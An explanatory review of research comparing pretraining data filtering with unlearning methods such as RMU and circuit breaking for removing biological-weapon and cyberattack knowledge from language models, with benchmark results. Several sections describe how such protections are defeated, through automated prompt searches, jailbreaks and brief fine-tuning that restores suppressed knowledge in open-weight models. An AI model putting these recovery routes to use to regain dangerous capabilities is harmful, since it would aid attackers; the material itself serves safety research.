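# Filtering dangerous training data compared with unlearning: inference from remaining clues and loss of capability

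## What filtering and unlearning do, and what "weaker" can mean

A large language model picks up much of what its training text contains as it learns to predict that text. Some of this is knowledge its developer doesn't want it to have, such as how to make a biological weapon. Filtering removes text on the dangerous subject, called the target domain, from the training corpus before training begins. Unlearning leaves the corpus unchanged and modifies the trained model so that it loses the knowledge, or at least no longer shows it.

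Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether filtering or unlearning is weaker. Those who think filtering is weaker argue that a model may infer the missing material from what remains, and that removing so much text harms its general ability. Those who think unlearning is weaker argue that unlearned knowledge tends to return quickly under further training. Others trust neither method on its own. These researchers do not all mean the same thing by "weaker", or even by "unlearning".

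### Where each method acts

Developers train a model in stages. The first and longest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large corpus by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, on 500 billion tokens from about 410 million web documents. They then finished with 50 billion tokens of a richer mix, about half of it scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and worked examples of instructions. After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller set of data, for instance to teach it to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests.

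A filter has to process every document before pretraining starts, so it must use little computation on each one. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to compile a list of 6,178 technical terms from papers on dual-use biology, research that serves medicine but could also help someone make a weapon. They kept any document with fewer than two of these terms, so a simple word search was enough to clear about 92 percent of the pretraining corpus. Their strict filter removed the rest. A more lenient version did the same for the web corpus, but it ran flagged documents from the mix used at the end of pretraining through a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled examples. It removed 5 percent of that mix, compared with 9 percent for the strict filter. Even the set-up that used the most computation added less than 1 percent to the computation required for training.

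Filters that use little compute make label errors, marking some dangerous texts as harmless and some harmless texts as dangerous. On labelled documents that included ordinary web pages, the word list caught 98 percent of the texts in the target domain, but only 44 percent of the texts it flagged belonged to that domain.

Unlearning starts from the finished model and a "forget set", a sample of text from the target domain. Most methods add a "retain set" that stands for the abilities to keep. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey, write the quantity that most such methods try to make small as

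$$J(\theta) = \lambda_f L_f(\theta) + \lambda_r L_r(\theta) + \gamma\,\Omega(\theta, \theta_0).$$

$\theta$ stands for the parameters of the changed model and $\theta_0$ for those of the original. $L_f$ falls as the unwanted knowledge disappears, $L_r$ rises when the model gets worse on the retain set, and $\Omega$ is an optional penalty for moving far from the original. The weights $\lambda_f$, $\lambda_r$ and $\gamma$ set the balance among these terms. In the simplest method, gradient ascent, $L_f$ is the ordinary training error on the forget set with its sign reversed, so each step makes the model worse at predicting that text. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used alternative, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which scrambles the model's internal activity on text from the target domain.

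Filtering requires finding every dangerous document among hundreds of millions, whereas unlearning needs only good samples of the subject and relies on the removal spreading from them to the rest of it. The biology forget set that Li and colleagues assembled, for example, has 24,453 papers.

### Two aims under one name

Unlearning began as a response to privacy law. The European Union's data protection regulation gives people the right to have their personal data erased, and researchers wondered how a company could honour such a request after a model had learned from the data. Unlearning in this sense aims to cancel the influence of particular documents. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for this sense alone. They define the ideal result as a model retrained from scratch on the training data $D$ without the part to delete, $F$.

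Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models, and the comparison has to be between probabilities. One common version allows a small tolerance, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. For every set $R$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[\text{unlearned} \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\text{retrained} \in R] + \delta,$$

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. With both tolerances at zero, nobody could tell from the resulting model whether its developer had unlearned the data or never used it.

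The other aim is to remove a capability, wherever it came from. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, call the first task "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for this one. Suppose a corpus holds 10,000 pages on beekeeping and the forget set holds 100 of them. Perfect untraining removes what those 100 pages contributed, which may be close to nothing, and the model can still answer questions about bees from the other 9,900. Perfect unlearning, as they define it, gives a model that behaves as if it had trained on none of the 10,000.

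When the aim is to cancel the influence of particular data, filtering cannot be the weaker method, because unlearning tries to imitate a model that never saw that data. Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, note that researchers often call retraining without the data the "gold standard" for this reason, and that they looked for substitutes because retraining is expensive. Triantafillou and colleagues use the same kind of model as their reference for removing whole subjects, but this requires a perfect filter. A real filter with label errors yields the ideal model only for the documents it caught.

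Unlearning cannot always reach this ideal. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that use only the forget set. Two models trained on the same data in a different order end up with somewhat different parameters, and in the simple linear models the paper analyses, each step of gradient ascent enlarges part of the difference. After enough steps $t$, the average squared gap between the two models' predictions is at least a constant times $(1+\rho)^{2t}$, with $\rho$ greater than zero, so the two cannot both match the same retrained model. Language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters diverged in the same way after fine-tuning on four data sets in four different orders, and they forgot most slowly when the forget set had come last. The result does not cover methods that also train on a retain set, such as RMU.

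A capability can also survive perfect retraining. Cooper and colleagues give the example of an image model whose developer removes every copyrighted picture of Spider-Man from the training data. The model may still produce something that looks like Spider-Man, because generative models combine what they have learned into things that were not in their training data. This is a failure if the aim was a model that cannot draw the character, but not if the aim was only to keep those pictures out of the training data. The worry that a filtered model will infer what its developer left out therefore matters only when the aim is to remove a capability.

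The scope of that aim is also less clear. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that has to forget that Paris is the capital of France must also forget that the Eiffel Tower stands in the French capital. Somebody has to decide this, because no list of documents settles it. Triantafillou and colleagues restrict their definition to subjects for which one can identify the relevant part of the training data, and leave out very general abilities that arise from many kinds of examples.

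Whether a lost ability counts as a failure also depends on the purpose of unlearning. Yoon and colleagues point out that if the deleted text helped the model reason better, faithful deletion must remove that improvement. A developer who only wants to remove a dangerous capability would consider the same loss an unwanted side effect. Most of the dispute over dangerous knowledge concerns capabilities, so this report uses "unlearning" in the wider sense from here on.

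### A standard for removing a capability

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, proposes a gold standard that differs from retraining and does not depend on any list of documents. By this standard, a developer has completely removed a capability when restoring it takes about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it. If a skilled attacker can restore the knowledge with a hundredth of those resources, most of it was still in the model.

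This standard is useful because it replaces the question of what a model "really" knows with how much work it takes to restore the capability. But the standard is relative, so a model can meet it in full and still be easy to retrain if the subject is easy to teach. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues thought that complete removal had so far proved technically hard to achieve. They thought that anything that makes the capability harder to restore still reduces risk, particularly for closed models, where the developer keeps the parameters and users can only send requests.

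A filtered model starts with an advantage here because it resembles the model that never had the capability. How closely it does so depends on what the filter missed and what the filtered model inferred.

### How researchers measure removal

The usual test of remaining knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Li and colleagues built it from 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, so blind guessing scores 25 percent. The questions test proxy knowledge, meaning facts that lead up to, border on or form part of the dangerous material but aren't dangerous enough to keep secret. To check that the proxy works, they also tested a model on 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to publish. It scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. A low WMDP score suggests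 that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score is weaker evidence that it could help one, because building a weapon also takes the ability to combine facts over many steps.

A model can do well on a multiple-choice test without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the biology part, WMDP-Bio. Three language models that saw only the answer options scored between 50 and 55 percent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the 405 questions that all three had guessed correctly, which left 868. They also made a fill-in version, in which the model never sees the options side by side. They compute the probability the model assigns to each answer, corrected for length, and count the most probable one as its choice.

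| Model | All WMDP-Bio questions | Guessable questions | Remaining 868 | Fill-in version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strict filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
| Lenient filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |

The strictly filtered model scores 40 percent on the full test, where chance is 25 percent, but much of that margin is probably test-taking skill. The model does best on the guessable questions, and it does no better than chance on the fill-in version. However, the fill-in version is harder, since even the unfiltered model scores only 36 percent on it, so it may miss some faint knowledge that multiple choice picks up.

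Open-ended questions, where a person or another model grades a free answer, are closer to real use but have the opposite weakness, because a model that refuses to answer or produces nonsense scores zero whatever it still knows. Yoon and colleagues argue that failure to answer is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge was removed, since rephrasing the question or training the model a little more often brings the answer back.

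Researchers can avoid questions altogether and measure loss, which is how badly a model predicts text. For a passage of $N$ tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The passage should be one that the model has not met in training, because Triantafillou and colleagues define learning as doing better on unseen examples of the same kind, and a model can memorise a page without learning the subject. Higher loss on unseen text from the target domain means less knowledge of it, but only up to a point. An unlearning method can push the loss well above that of a model that never studied the subject, and such a model is damaged, which is not the same as ignorant. A comparison with a filtered model shows where ignorance lies.

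The standard way to check that a model has kept its other knowledge is a general benchmark such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects from law to physics. An average over all the subjects can hide the most important loss, which is of adjacent knowledge, meaning harmless material close to the target domain. Li and colleagues found that their unlearning method left college biology scores largely intact but sharply lowered scores on introductory virology. O'Brien and colleagues therefore report school and college biology separately from the 53 subjects that have little to do with biology. They also test everyday physical reasoning and reading comprehension, and Li and colleagues also test conversation.

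The last measure is closest to Shah and colleagues' standard. Researchers fine-tune the model on text from the target domain and record how much training it takes before the knowledge returns. They call this tamper resistance and count it in steps (single updates of the parameters), examples or tokens. These counts are hard to compare across papers. In the earlier work that O'Brien and colleagues surveyed, the longest runs ranged from 8 to 3,000 steps, and resisting 8 steps of fine-tuning is very little evidence of tamper resistance. O'Brien and colleagues' own runs lasted 10,000 steps and used 305 million tokens. A fair test also needs a model that never had the knowledge, to show how quickly the knowledge can be taught from scratch.

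Not every model has to withstand later fine-tuning. Li and colleagues left it out of the threats that RMU was meant to meet, reasoning that a company with a closed model can apply unlearning just before deploying it. But once a developer publishes the parameters, the developer cannot recall them, and anyone can train the model further.

### Three questions in one word

"Weaker" can therefore mean three things. A method may leave more knowledge in the model, including knowledge inferred from clues in the remaining data. It may remove more of what the developer wanted to keep. Or its effect may not last through further training. Xu and colleagues divide the evidence on unlearning in a similar way. Efficacy covers the knowledge that remains, specificity and utility cover the damage elsewhere, and robustness and persistence cover how well the removal holds up.

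A method can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. A model that produced gibberish on every subject would have no knowledge left to find, but it would be useless. A model that had only learned to refuse questions about viruses might keep all its other abilities but lose the refusal after a few minutes of fine-tuning. The argument that filtering is weaker is about remaining knowledge and lost ability, while the main reply is about durability, so both could be right.

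## The case that filtering is weaker than unlearning

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) argue briefly that filtering is weaker than unlearning in a footnote to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. The paper sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, only two of which dealt with unlearning. The footnote accompanies a description of RMU, the unlearning method from *The WMDP Benchmark*. Delaney and colleagues thought that training a model on a corpus without any dangerous information was "likely to be less effective", because the model may infer the information from clues in the remaining text and its general ability may suffer "if too much training data is removed".

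The footnote is a single sentence, and Delaney and colleagues cite no experiment or estimate to support it. They also assume a corpus free of any reference to the dangerous material, so they expect even a perfect filter to fall short. They consider what a model knows and can do when its training ends, but don't discuss whether either kind of removal would last.

By contrast, they could cite published results for unlearning. RMU had brought scores on dangerous biology and computer security close to chance, with small losses on general benchmarks. The footnote therefore compares the measured success of unlearning with a guess about how filtering would turn out.

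### How RMU works

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations, and later layers work only with what earlier ones pass on. Li and colleagues started from the idea that these activations encode what the model knows about the world. If so, disturbing them whenever the text concerns a particular subject should remove the model's knowledge of that subject.

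RMU keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy. Before training starts, it picks one layer and draws a random direction $u$, a vector of length one that stays the same throughout. It then feeds the second copy text from the target domain and measures how far the activations at that layer are from a multiple of $u$:

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,u\rVert^2\right].$$

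Here $x$ is a passage of $|x|$ tokens, $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the activations at token $t$, and $c$ sets how large the activations should become. Training reduces this quantity, which pushes the activations at every token towards the same meaningless point. Li and colleagues' experiments suggested that the size of the activations matters as well as their direction, because later layers have trouble processing very large activations from earlier ones.

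On its own, this would soon ruin the model for everything else. A second term holds the activations on ordinary text close to those of the frozen copy:

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\rVert^2\right].$$

RMU minimises $L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$, where $\alpha$ sets how strongly it protects the rest of the model. This is the general unlearning formula given earlier, without the optional penalty for moving far from the original parameters. Li and colleagues found they needed to change only the chosen layer and the two before it, which saves memory and makes the method practical for larger models. To remove two subjects, they alternated updates between biology and computer security.

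The texts for the first term were biology papers and passages from GitHub. Li and colleagues kept the benchmark's own questions out of training because they wanted a method that could remove a whole subject from samples alone. They didn't try to unlearn chemistry because they weren't sure that the safety benefit would outweigh the damage to the model.

Li and colleagues had collected harmless texts on biology and computing for the second term, but they used Wikipedia articles instead because RMU worked better when the protected text was clearly different from the dangerous text. Delaney and colleagues describe RMU as preserving related harmless concepts, yet this training does not specifically protect those concepts. Li and colleagues themselves say that RMU cannot precisely separate what to remove from what to keep when the protected text is this general.

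### The results from 2024

Li and colleagues tested RMU on three openly available chat models. The table gives the models' 2024 scores before and after unlearning. WMDP and MMLU scores are percentages of correct answers, where random guessing would score 25. MT-Bench is a test of conversation scored out of ten.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP computer security | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
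| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

RMU lowered biology scores by 32 to 45 points and MMLU by two points at most. Earlier unlearning methods performed much worse. Of the three that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr-7B, the one that removed the most biology knowledge still left the biology score at 43.8 percent, while lowering MMLU by seven points and the conversation score from 7.33 to 1.43. RMU is still a common baseline. For example, *DETER* (2026), a study of suppressing knowledge during pretraining, compares its own method with RMU.

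Two further tests suggested that the knowledge was really gone. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the right answers from the unlearned models' activations, and it did little better than chance at any layer. With an earlier version of the method, they also ran an automated search for prompts that would make Yi-34B answer one question from each subject. The search succeeded against the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on one graphics processor.

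These results show that RMU was much better than older unlearning methods, but not that it was better than filtering, because Li and colleagues didn't test a filtered model. Their scores also can't be compared directly with those of a model filtered later. O'Brien and colleagues' strictly filtered model scored 40 percent on the biology questions, well above the 31 percent of Zephyr-7B after RMU, but test-taking skill alone can lift a model well above chance on these questions. The gibberish and the near-chance score both suggest that RMU also disrupts the model's ability to handle the question. That may well frustrate an attacker, but it isn't evidence that less knowledge remains.

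Li and colleagues preferred unlearning because a company can apply it after customers fine-tune a closed model, which can put dangerous knowledge back into a filtered one. Unlearning also leaves the company with the original model. Li and colleagues suggested offering the unlearned version to the public and the original to approved users such as virologists and security professionals. A developer who filters would have to train a second model to do the same.

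This argument from timing needs no assumption about what models can infer, but it holds only for closed models.

### Suppressing behaviour or predicting it from data

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) made a more developed version of the case in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They found that ordinary unlearning only suppresses knowledge, and proposed training a fresh model to imitate the unlearned one. They treat a model trained on perfectly filtered data as the gold standard, but object that developers can't filter a real corpus anywhere near perfectly.

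When Lee and colleagues posted their work online in June 2025, Fabien Roger, a researcher who has also worked on unlearning, asked how their method differed from filtering. A member of the team replied that the two differ in when and how a developer identifies what is harmful. A developer who filters has to predict which texts will give rise to a capability, while one who unlearns can wait until the model shows the capability and then suppress it. This matters most when a dangerous ability comes from combining individually harmless facts.

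Suppose a bakery wants to keep its secret recipe out of a model. It filters every copy of the recipe out of the training data, but the filter keeps a supplier's invoice, an allergy notice and an interview about oven temperatures, because none of them is a recipe. Once the model is trained, the bakery can prompt it for the recipe and check the output. The worry in the 2024 footnote is that such clues exist, and the further point in the 2025 argument is that a developer may not recognise them in advance.

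Unlearning is also easier to retry. Addie Foote, another co-author, pointed out that a developer can repeat it until the model behaves as intended, but can see a filter's effect only after pretraining.

Another argument for unlearning is that it needs fewer labels. Lee and colleagues pretrained a small model of 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and treated Korean as the knowledge to remove. Unlearning needed labels for less than 0.01 percent of the pretraining data, while they argued that filtering would have required labels for all of it.

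Roger wasn't persuaded. As he understood it, RMU roughly trains a model to produce noise if a text looks harmful and to behave normally otherwise, so an unlearned model would contain its own classifier, learned from a few labelled examples. A developer could use the same examples to train an ordinary classifier, test and improve it before pretraining, and run it over the whole corpus. Roger also doubted that a developer would learn much more by watching the model's behaviour. Since unlearning is shallow, a model that gives no useful help with a dangerous task may still predict dangerous text well. Checking for this takes about as much effort as checking whether a classifier recognises the same text, and is about as informative.

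Roger seems to be right about the labels. The 0.01 percent is the share of examples that someone has to label, but a filter can also start from a small labelled sample and have a program classify the rest. O'Brien and colleagues built their filters in much this way. The experiment is also a poor test of the difference, because a program can tell Korean from English by the alphabet alone.

The argument about behaviour is harder to settle. Foote replied that testing a classifier many times doesn't help if nobody knows what the ideal classifier would flag. That is a fair objection to filtering, but it applies to RMU too. Li and colleagues built their forget set by collecting papers on the subject, as someone designing a filter would, rather than from harmful answers they had observed. Observing the model helps a developer judge whether unlearning worked, but the developer still has to choose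 the texts to train on.

Foote accepted that unlearning followed by imitation is conceptually similar to filtering followed by pretraining, but argued for unlearning on the basis of practical differences. Foote suspected that small changes in an unlearned model's predictions on harmless text matter, while Roger was only about 60 percent sure that the two approaches would give the same result with RMU. Neither had run the experiment that would settle the question. The strongest argument for unlearning left after this exchange is that, if a developer discovers a dangerous capability in a finished model, unlearning is much quicker to try than a new filter and another round of pretraining.

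### The difficulty of labelling a corpus

Shah and colleagues call filtering the most intuitive way to prevent a capability, but they raise a more ordinary objection to it. A developer has to classify every piece of training data as harmless or harmful, which they expect to be expensive and somewhat inaccurate. Missing a dangerous text leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, and removing a harmless one deprives the model of useful knowledge.

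*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes getting good labels at this scale as the critical challenge for filtering. It gives the example of O'Brien and colleagues' word list, which removed more than 8 percent of the training data because it flagged more harmless text than dangerous text. The paper also discusses methods that confine dangerous knowledge to one part of a network. These methods can still work when labels identify only half of the harmful examples, an error rate at which filtering fails.

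Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that filtering out whole documents can also throw away a lot of good text, because unwanted tokens often turn up in otherwise harmless documents. This supports the second half of the 2024 footnote. But they recommend filtering individual tokens, because they consider it extremely hard to remove a capability once a model has it.

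The objection that filtering is too expensive is much weaker now than when Shah and colleagues wrote, because O'Brien and colleagues' filters needed little computation. Accuracy remains a problem, though perhaps a smaller one than it seemed. According to *DETER*, Rathi and Radford found that token-level filtering still works with imperfect labels if the developer uses enough computation for pretraining.

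### What the argument assumes

The case that filtering is weaker overall combines several claims, and some of them could be true while others are false:

1. The text that remains after filtering contains enough clues to reconstruct the dangerous knowledge, and the model is able to put them together.
2. A filter strict enough to work removes so much text, or such useful text, that the model's other abilities suffer noticeably.
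3. Developers can't label a corpus accurately enough at a reasonable cost.
4. A dangerous capability is easier to recognise in a trained model's behaviour than in the texts that produce it.
5. Unlearning on a sample of the subject removes the rest of the subject as well.
6. The removal either survives further training or doesn't have to, because the model stays closed.
7. Unlearning doesn't suffer from inference and loss of ability itself, or suffers less than filtering does.

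Delaney and colleagues never state that unlearning avoids these two faults, but their comparison depends on it. An unlearned model is trained on everything a filtered model is trained on, including all the clues, plus the dangerous text. If a filtered model can infer the dangerous information from the clues, an unlearned model should be able to as well.

RMU might block inferred answers as well as memorised ones, because it scrambles the model's activations on text about the subject, whatever the source of the knowledge. A filter does nothing about knowledge that the model infers. RMU would therefore have an advantage, but only while the suppression lasts, and Lee and colleagues found that a few steps of fine-tuning can reverse ordinary unlearning.

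Lee and colleagues also considered whether a capable model could infer what it had been made to unlearn. They replied that inferring the information would probably be harder than remembering it, and that the extra reasoning would be easier to detect. Some details, such as the security measures around a particular data centre, may be very hard to infer. These replies are sensible, but they apply equally well to a filtered model.

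Unlearning also reduces a model's abilities. RMU sharply lowered scores on introductory virology and computer security, and O'Brien and colleagues describe existing unlearning methods as prone to major side effects. Shah and colleagues warn that removing a capability may harm beneficial uses too much to be practical. Showing that filtering reduces ability more would therefore require applying both methods to the same kind of model and removing the same amount of dangerous knowledge. Neither Delaney and colleagues nor Li and colleagues made this comparison.

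## The case that filtering is stronger

In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues published the closest thing to that comparison. They trained several models on filtered text and one on the full corpus, then used a post-training method to suppress the unfiltered model's dangerous knowledge. They gave all the models the same tests. The two approaches performed about equally well at first, but filtering did far better after further training.

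### Ignorance and suppression

People who prefer filtering start from the intuition that nobody can extract knowledge a model never learned. Someone who wants dangerous help from a chat model usually has to jailbreak it, which means getting past its training to refuse. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a jailbreak is only useful if the model knows something worth extracting. A model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to be much help to a bomb-maker, even if it never refuses.

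They think that methods applied after pretraining mostly leave the knowledge in the model's parameters. They quote Jain and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds a "wrapper" that makes them look different. A little more fine-tuning on a related task can then bring a hidden capability back. Similarly, a patient reader can still find a cookbook that a library removed from its catalogue and left on the shelf, but not one the library never bought.

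If this view is right, suppressed knowledge should return after very little further training, perhaps even training on another subject. A filtered model should gain the knowledge only by training on the subject itself, and only as fast as it can learn new material.

The difference between filtering and unlearning matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. A company can screen the inputs and outputs of a closed model, but users of an open model can turn that screening off. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed earlier attempts to make open models resist retraining and found that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, often fewer, consistently undid them.

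### How the models were built

O'Brien and colleagues trained all their models with the same architecture and settings, on 550 billion tokens each. Only the text differed, so the researchers could attribute differences in knowledge to the filter. Filtering left less text, so they used a little of it twice to reach 550 billion tokens. Each run took about five days on 128 high-end graphics processors.

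O'Brien and colleagues did not intend these models to compete with commercial ones. They trained only until the unfiltered model could answer half the WMDP biology questions, and used the rest of their computing budget to try different filters. They also added extra scientific text to the last stage of training so that the unfiltered model would know enough biology for a filter to make a visible difference.

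The word list behind the filter came from 15,231 papers in the target domain. A language model extracted technical terms from each paper, then checked that each term was relevant to biological risk. O'Brien and colleagues kept a term only if at least 40 percent of its occurrences were in papers from the target domain rather than in general biology papers. The list is still broad. It includes "memory B cells", "inactivated vaccine" and "firefly luciferase", a light-producing enzyme that biologists use as a marker in many kinds of experiments.

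The strict filter, which used only this list, removed 8.42 percent of the web documents used in pretraining and 9.36 percent of the documents in the final mix. The lenient filter added a classifier for the final mix.

The expert-labelled examples for training that classifier were nearly all scientific papers, but dangerous knowledge on the web might also appear in a lecture or a news story. O'Brien and colleagues therefore had one language model rewrite papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles, and another label about 75,000 ordinary web documents that contained terms from the list. They set the classifier to remove a document if any part of it had more than about a 1 percent chance of belonging to the target domain.

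O'Brien and colleagues also built a version that removed a document only when the classifier put the chance that it was dangerous above 50 percent. Used throughout training, this version removed 0.94 percent of the web documents, compared with 8.42 percent for the strict filter. Most of what the strict filter removed was therefore text that the classifier rated as probably harmless. The researchers accepted this because they were more worried about missing dangerous text than about losing harmless text.

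The filter was cheap to run. They estimated the computation needed to train one model as

$$C = 8.32\,P D,$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. A common rule of thumb uses 6 in place of 8.32, but their set-up repeated some calculations to save memory. With 6.86 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens, this gives about $3.14 \times 10^{22}$ arithmetic operations. Building the most expensive filter and running it over the whole corpus took about $2.62 \times 10^{20}$, or 0.83 percent as much. About half of that went on generating synthetic text with a language model, which a developer has to do only once.

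The share should also shrink as models grow, because filtering a corpus takes the same amount of compute regardless of the size of the model trained on it. With the same filter and text, the share would fall to about 0.08 percent for a model with ten times as many parameters.

### Circuit breaking

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024. They chose it because Che and colleagues had found in an earlier benchmark that it resisted tampering better than the other available methods. O'Brien and colleagues did not use TAR, which was designed specifically to resist tampering, because it needed a lot of computation and was hard to get right. Earlier studies had also found that TAR made models less fluent and still failed under fine-tuning.

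Like RMU, circuit breaking disrupts a model's activations when it processes text from the target domain. It leaves the original parameters alone and adds small sets of trainable numbers, called adapters, at several layers. O'Brien and colleagues put them at six of the model's 32 layers. Training then pursues two goals. On harmless text, the activations should stay as they were. On text from the target domain, the new activations $b$ should be at right angles to the activations $a$ that the original model would have produced:

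$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert} = 0.$$

A vector at right angles to the original has no component along it, so later layers that relied on the original direction no longer receive the information it carried. RMU pushes the activations towards a fixed random point, whereas circuit breaking allows any activations sufficiently unlike the originals.

O'Brien and colleagues tried a second version that added latent adversarial training, which makes small changes to the model's activations to bring out the unwanted knowledge and trains the model to withhold it anyway. The two versions performed about equally well overall, though the second tended to resist some hostile prompts better.

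Circuit breaking counts as unlearning in the wider sense, and O'Brien and colleagues list it among methods that others call unlearning. But they didn't test RMU, the method the 2024 footnote referred to, and they called comparing filtering with unlearning algorithms a promising direction for later research. So the experiment compares filtering with one strong post-training method, and how far the result extends to others depends on whether they also leave the knowledge in place.

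### Knowledge and general ability after training

Neither method was clearly better when the models were tested as they came out of training. Filtering did best on the fill-in questions, where the strictly filtered model scored at chance. On multiple choice, both filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered one, but circuit breaking lowered scores further.

The multiple-choice result may overstate the advantage of circuit breaking. Like RMU, circuit breaking interferes with how the model processes the question, so it probably removes some test-taking skill along with the knowledge. The fill-in test seems to be a fairer measure of missing knowledge.

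Filtered models could also have scored badly because the filter had removed exam-style text, leaving them unfamiliar with the format. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning the unfiltered model and the leniently filtered one on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after removing suspicious biology. Both models improved by about two points on the 868 questions that are hard to guess, but a gap of almost ten points remained between them because the filtered model knew less.

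O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering and circuit breaking against hostile prompts. Circuit breaking held up better when the prompt contained worked examples, but filtering held up better on average when they used an automated search for text that would draw out correct answers.

To see whether filtering reduced other abilities, the researchers ran four general benchmarks on models trained with every combination of filters. PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning, LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag asks for a plausible continuation. All figures are percentages of correct answers, and higher is better except on the fill-in biology test.

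| Filter on web text | Filter on final mix | Fill-in biology | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 36.3 | 44.9 | 76.4 | 47.1 | 55.8 | 56.1 |
| Word list | Word list | 24.4 | 43.2 | 75.7 | 47.3 | 55.9 | 55.5 |
| Word list | Word list and classifier | 26.8 | 44.8 | 76.9 | 54.1 | 55.8 | 57.9 |
| Word list and classifier | Word list and classifier | 25.7 | 43.9 | 78.4 | 51.8 | 55.4 | 57.4 |
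| Word list and classifier | Word list | 25.2 | 43.2 | 77.2 | 48.9 | 55.7 | 56.2 |

The strict filter, in the second row, lowered the score on MMLU, which includes some biology, by 1.7 points and the average by about half a point. The lenient filter, in the third row, barely changed the MMLU score and had a higher average than the unfiltered model. That lead comes almost entirely from LAMBADA and probably means little, because O'Brien and colleagues recorded a LAMBADA score of 51.9 percent in a separate test of the same unfiltered model. With one model for each combination, small effects are hard to tell from chance.

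Still, the result counts against the claim that filtering must damage general ability. The strict filter removed about one document in twelve, most of them harmless, and the model's general ability barely declined. O'Brien and colleagues had expected a larger loss. They concluded that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much, and that a more accurate filter could do as well while removing far less. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reported in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that filtering also preserved useful abilities in an experiment at Anthropic. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that removing single tokens further reduced the loss of useful abilities.

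### What further training brought back

In the most telling test, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles containing no dangerous text, much as a company might train a model on its own documents. The biology scores of the models protected by circuit breaking soon recovered, while the filtered models' scores didn't change.

The articles can't have taught the models the biology, because the filtered models were trained on the same articles without improving on the test. The knowledge that came back must already have been in the circuit-broken models, as Jain and colleagues' "wrapper" account would predict. The result also means that somebody with no knowledge of biology can remove this protection from an open model by accident.

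The harder test was to train the models on the WMDP project's biology forget set, a harmless stand-in for the dangerous subject. The set includes the papers that the evaluation questions came from. Each run covered 305 million tokens in 10,000 steps and took about 17 hours on two graphics processors.

Circuit breaking failed early in these runs, and the scores returned to about the level of the unfiltered model. The filtered models learned more slowly and still scored noticeably lower than the unfiltered model at the end. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering improved on post-training methods by more than a factor of ten.

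O'Brien and colleagues call a filtered model "resistant" if it still scores below the unfiltered model after the extra training, and they acknowledge that its score rises. They don't expect a filter to withstand an unlimited supply of good data. The 305 million tokens used in the extra training were only about 1/1,800 of the models' original training data.

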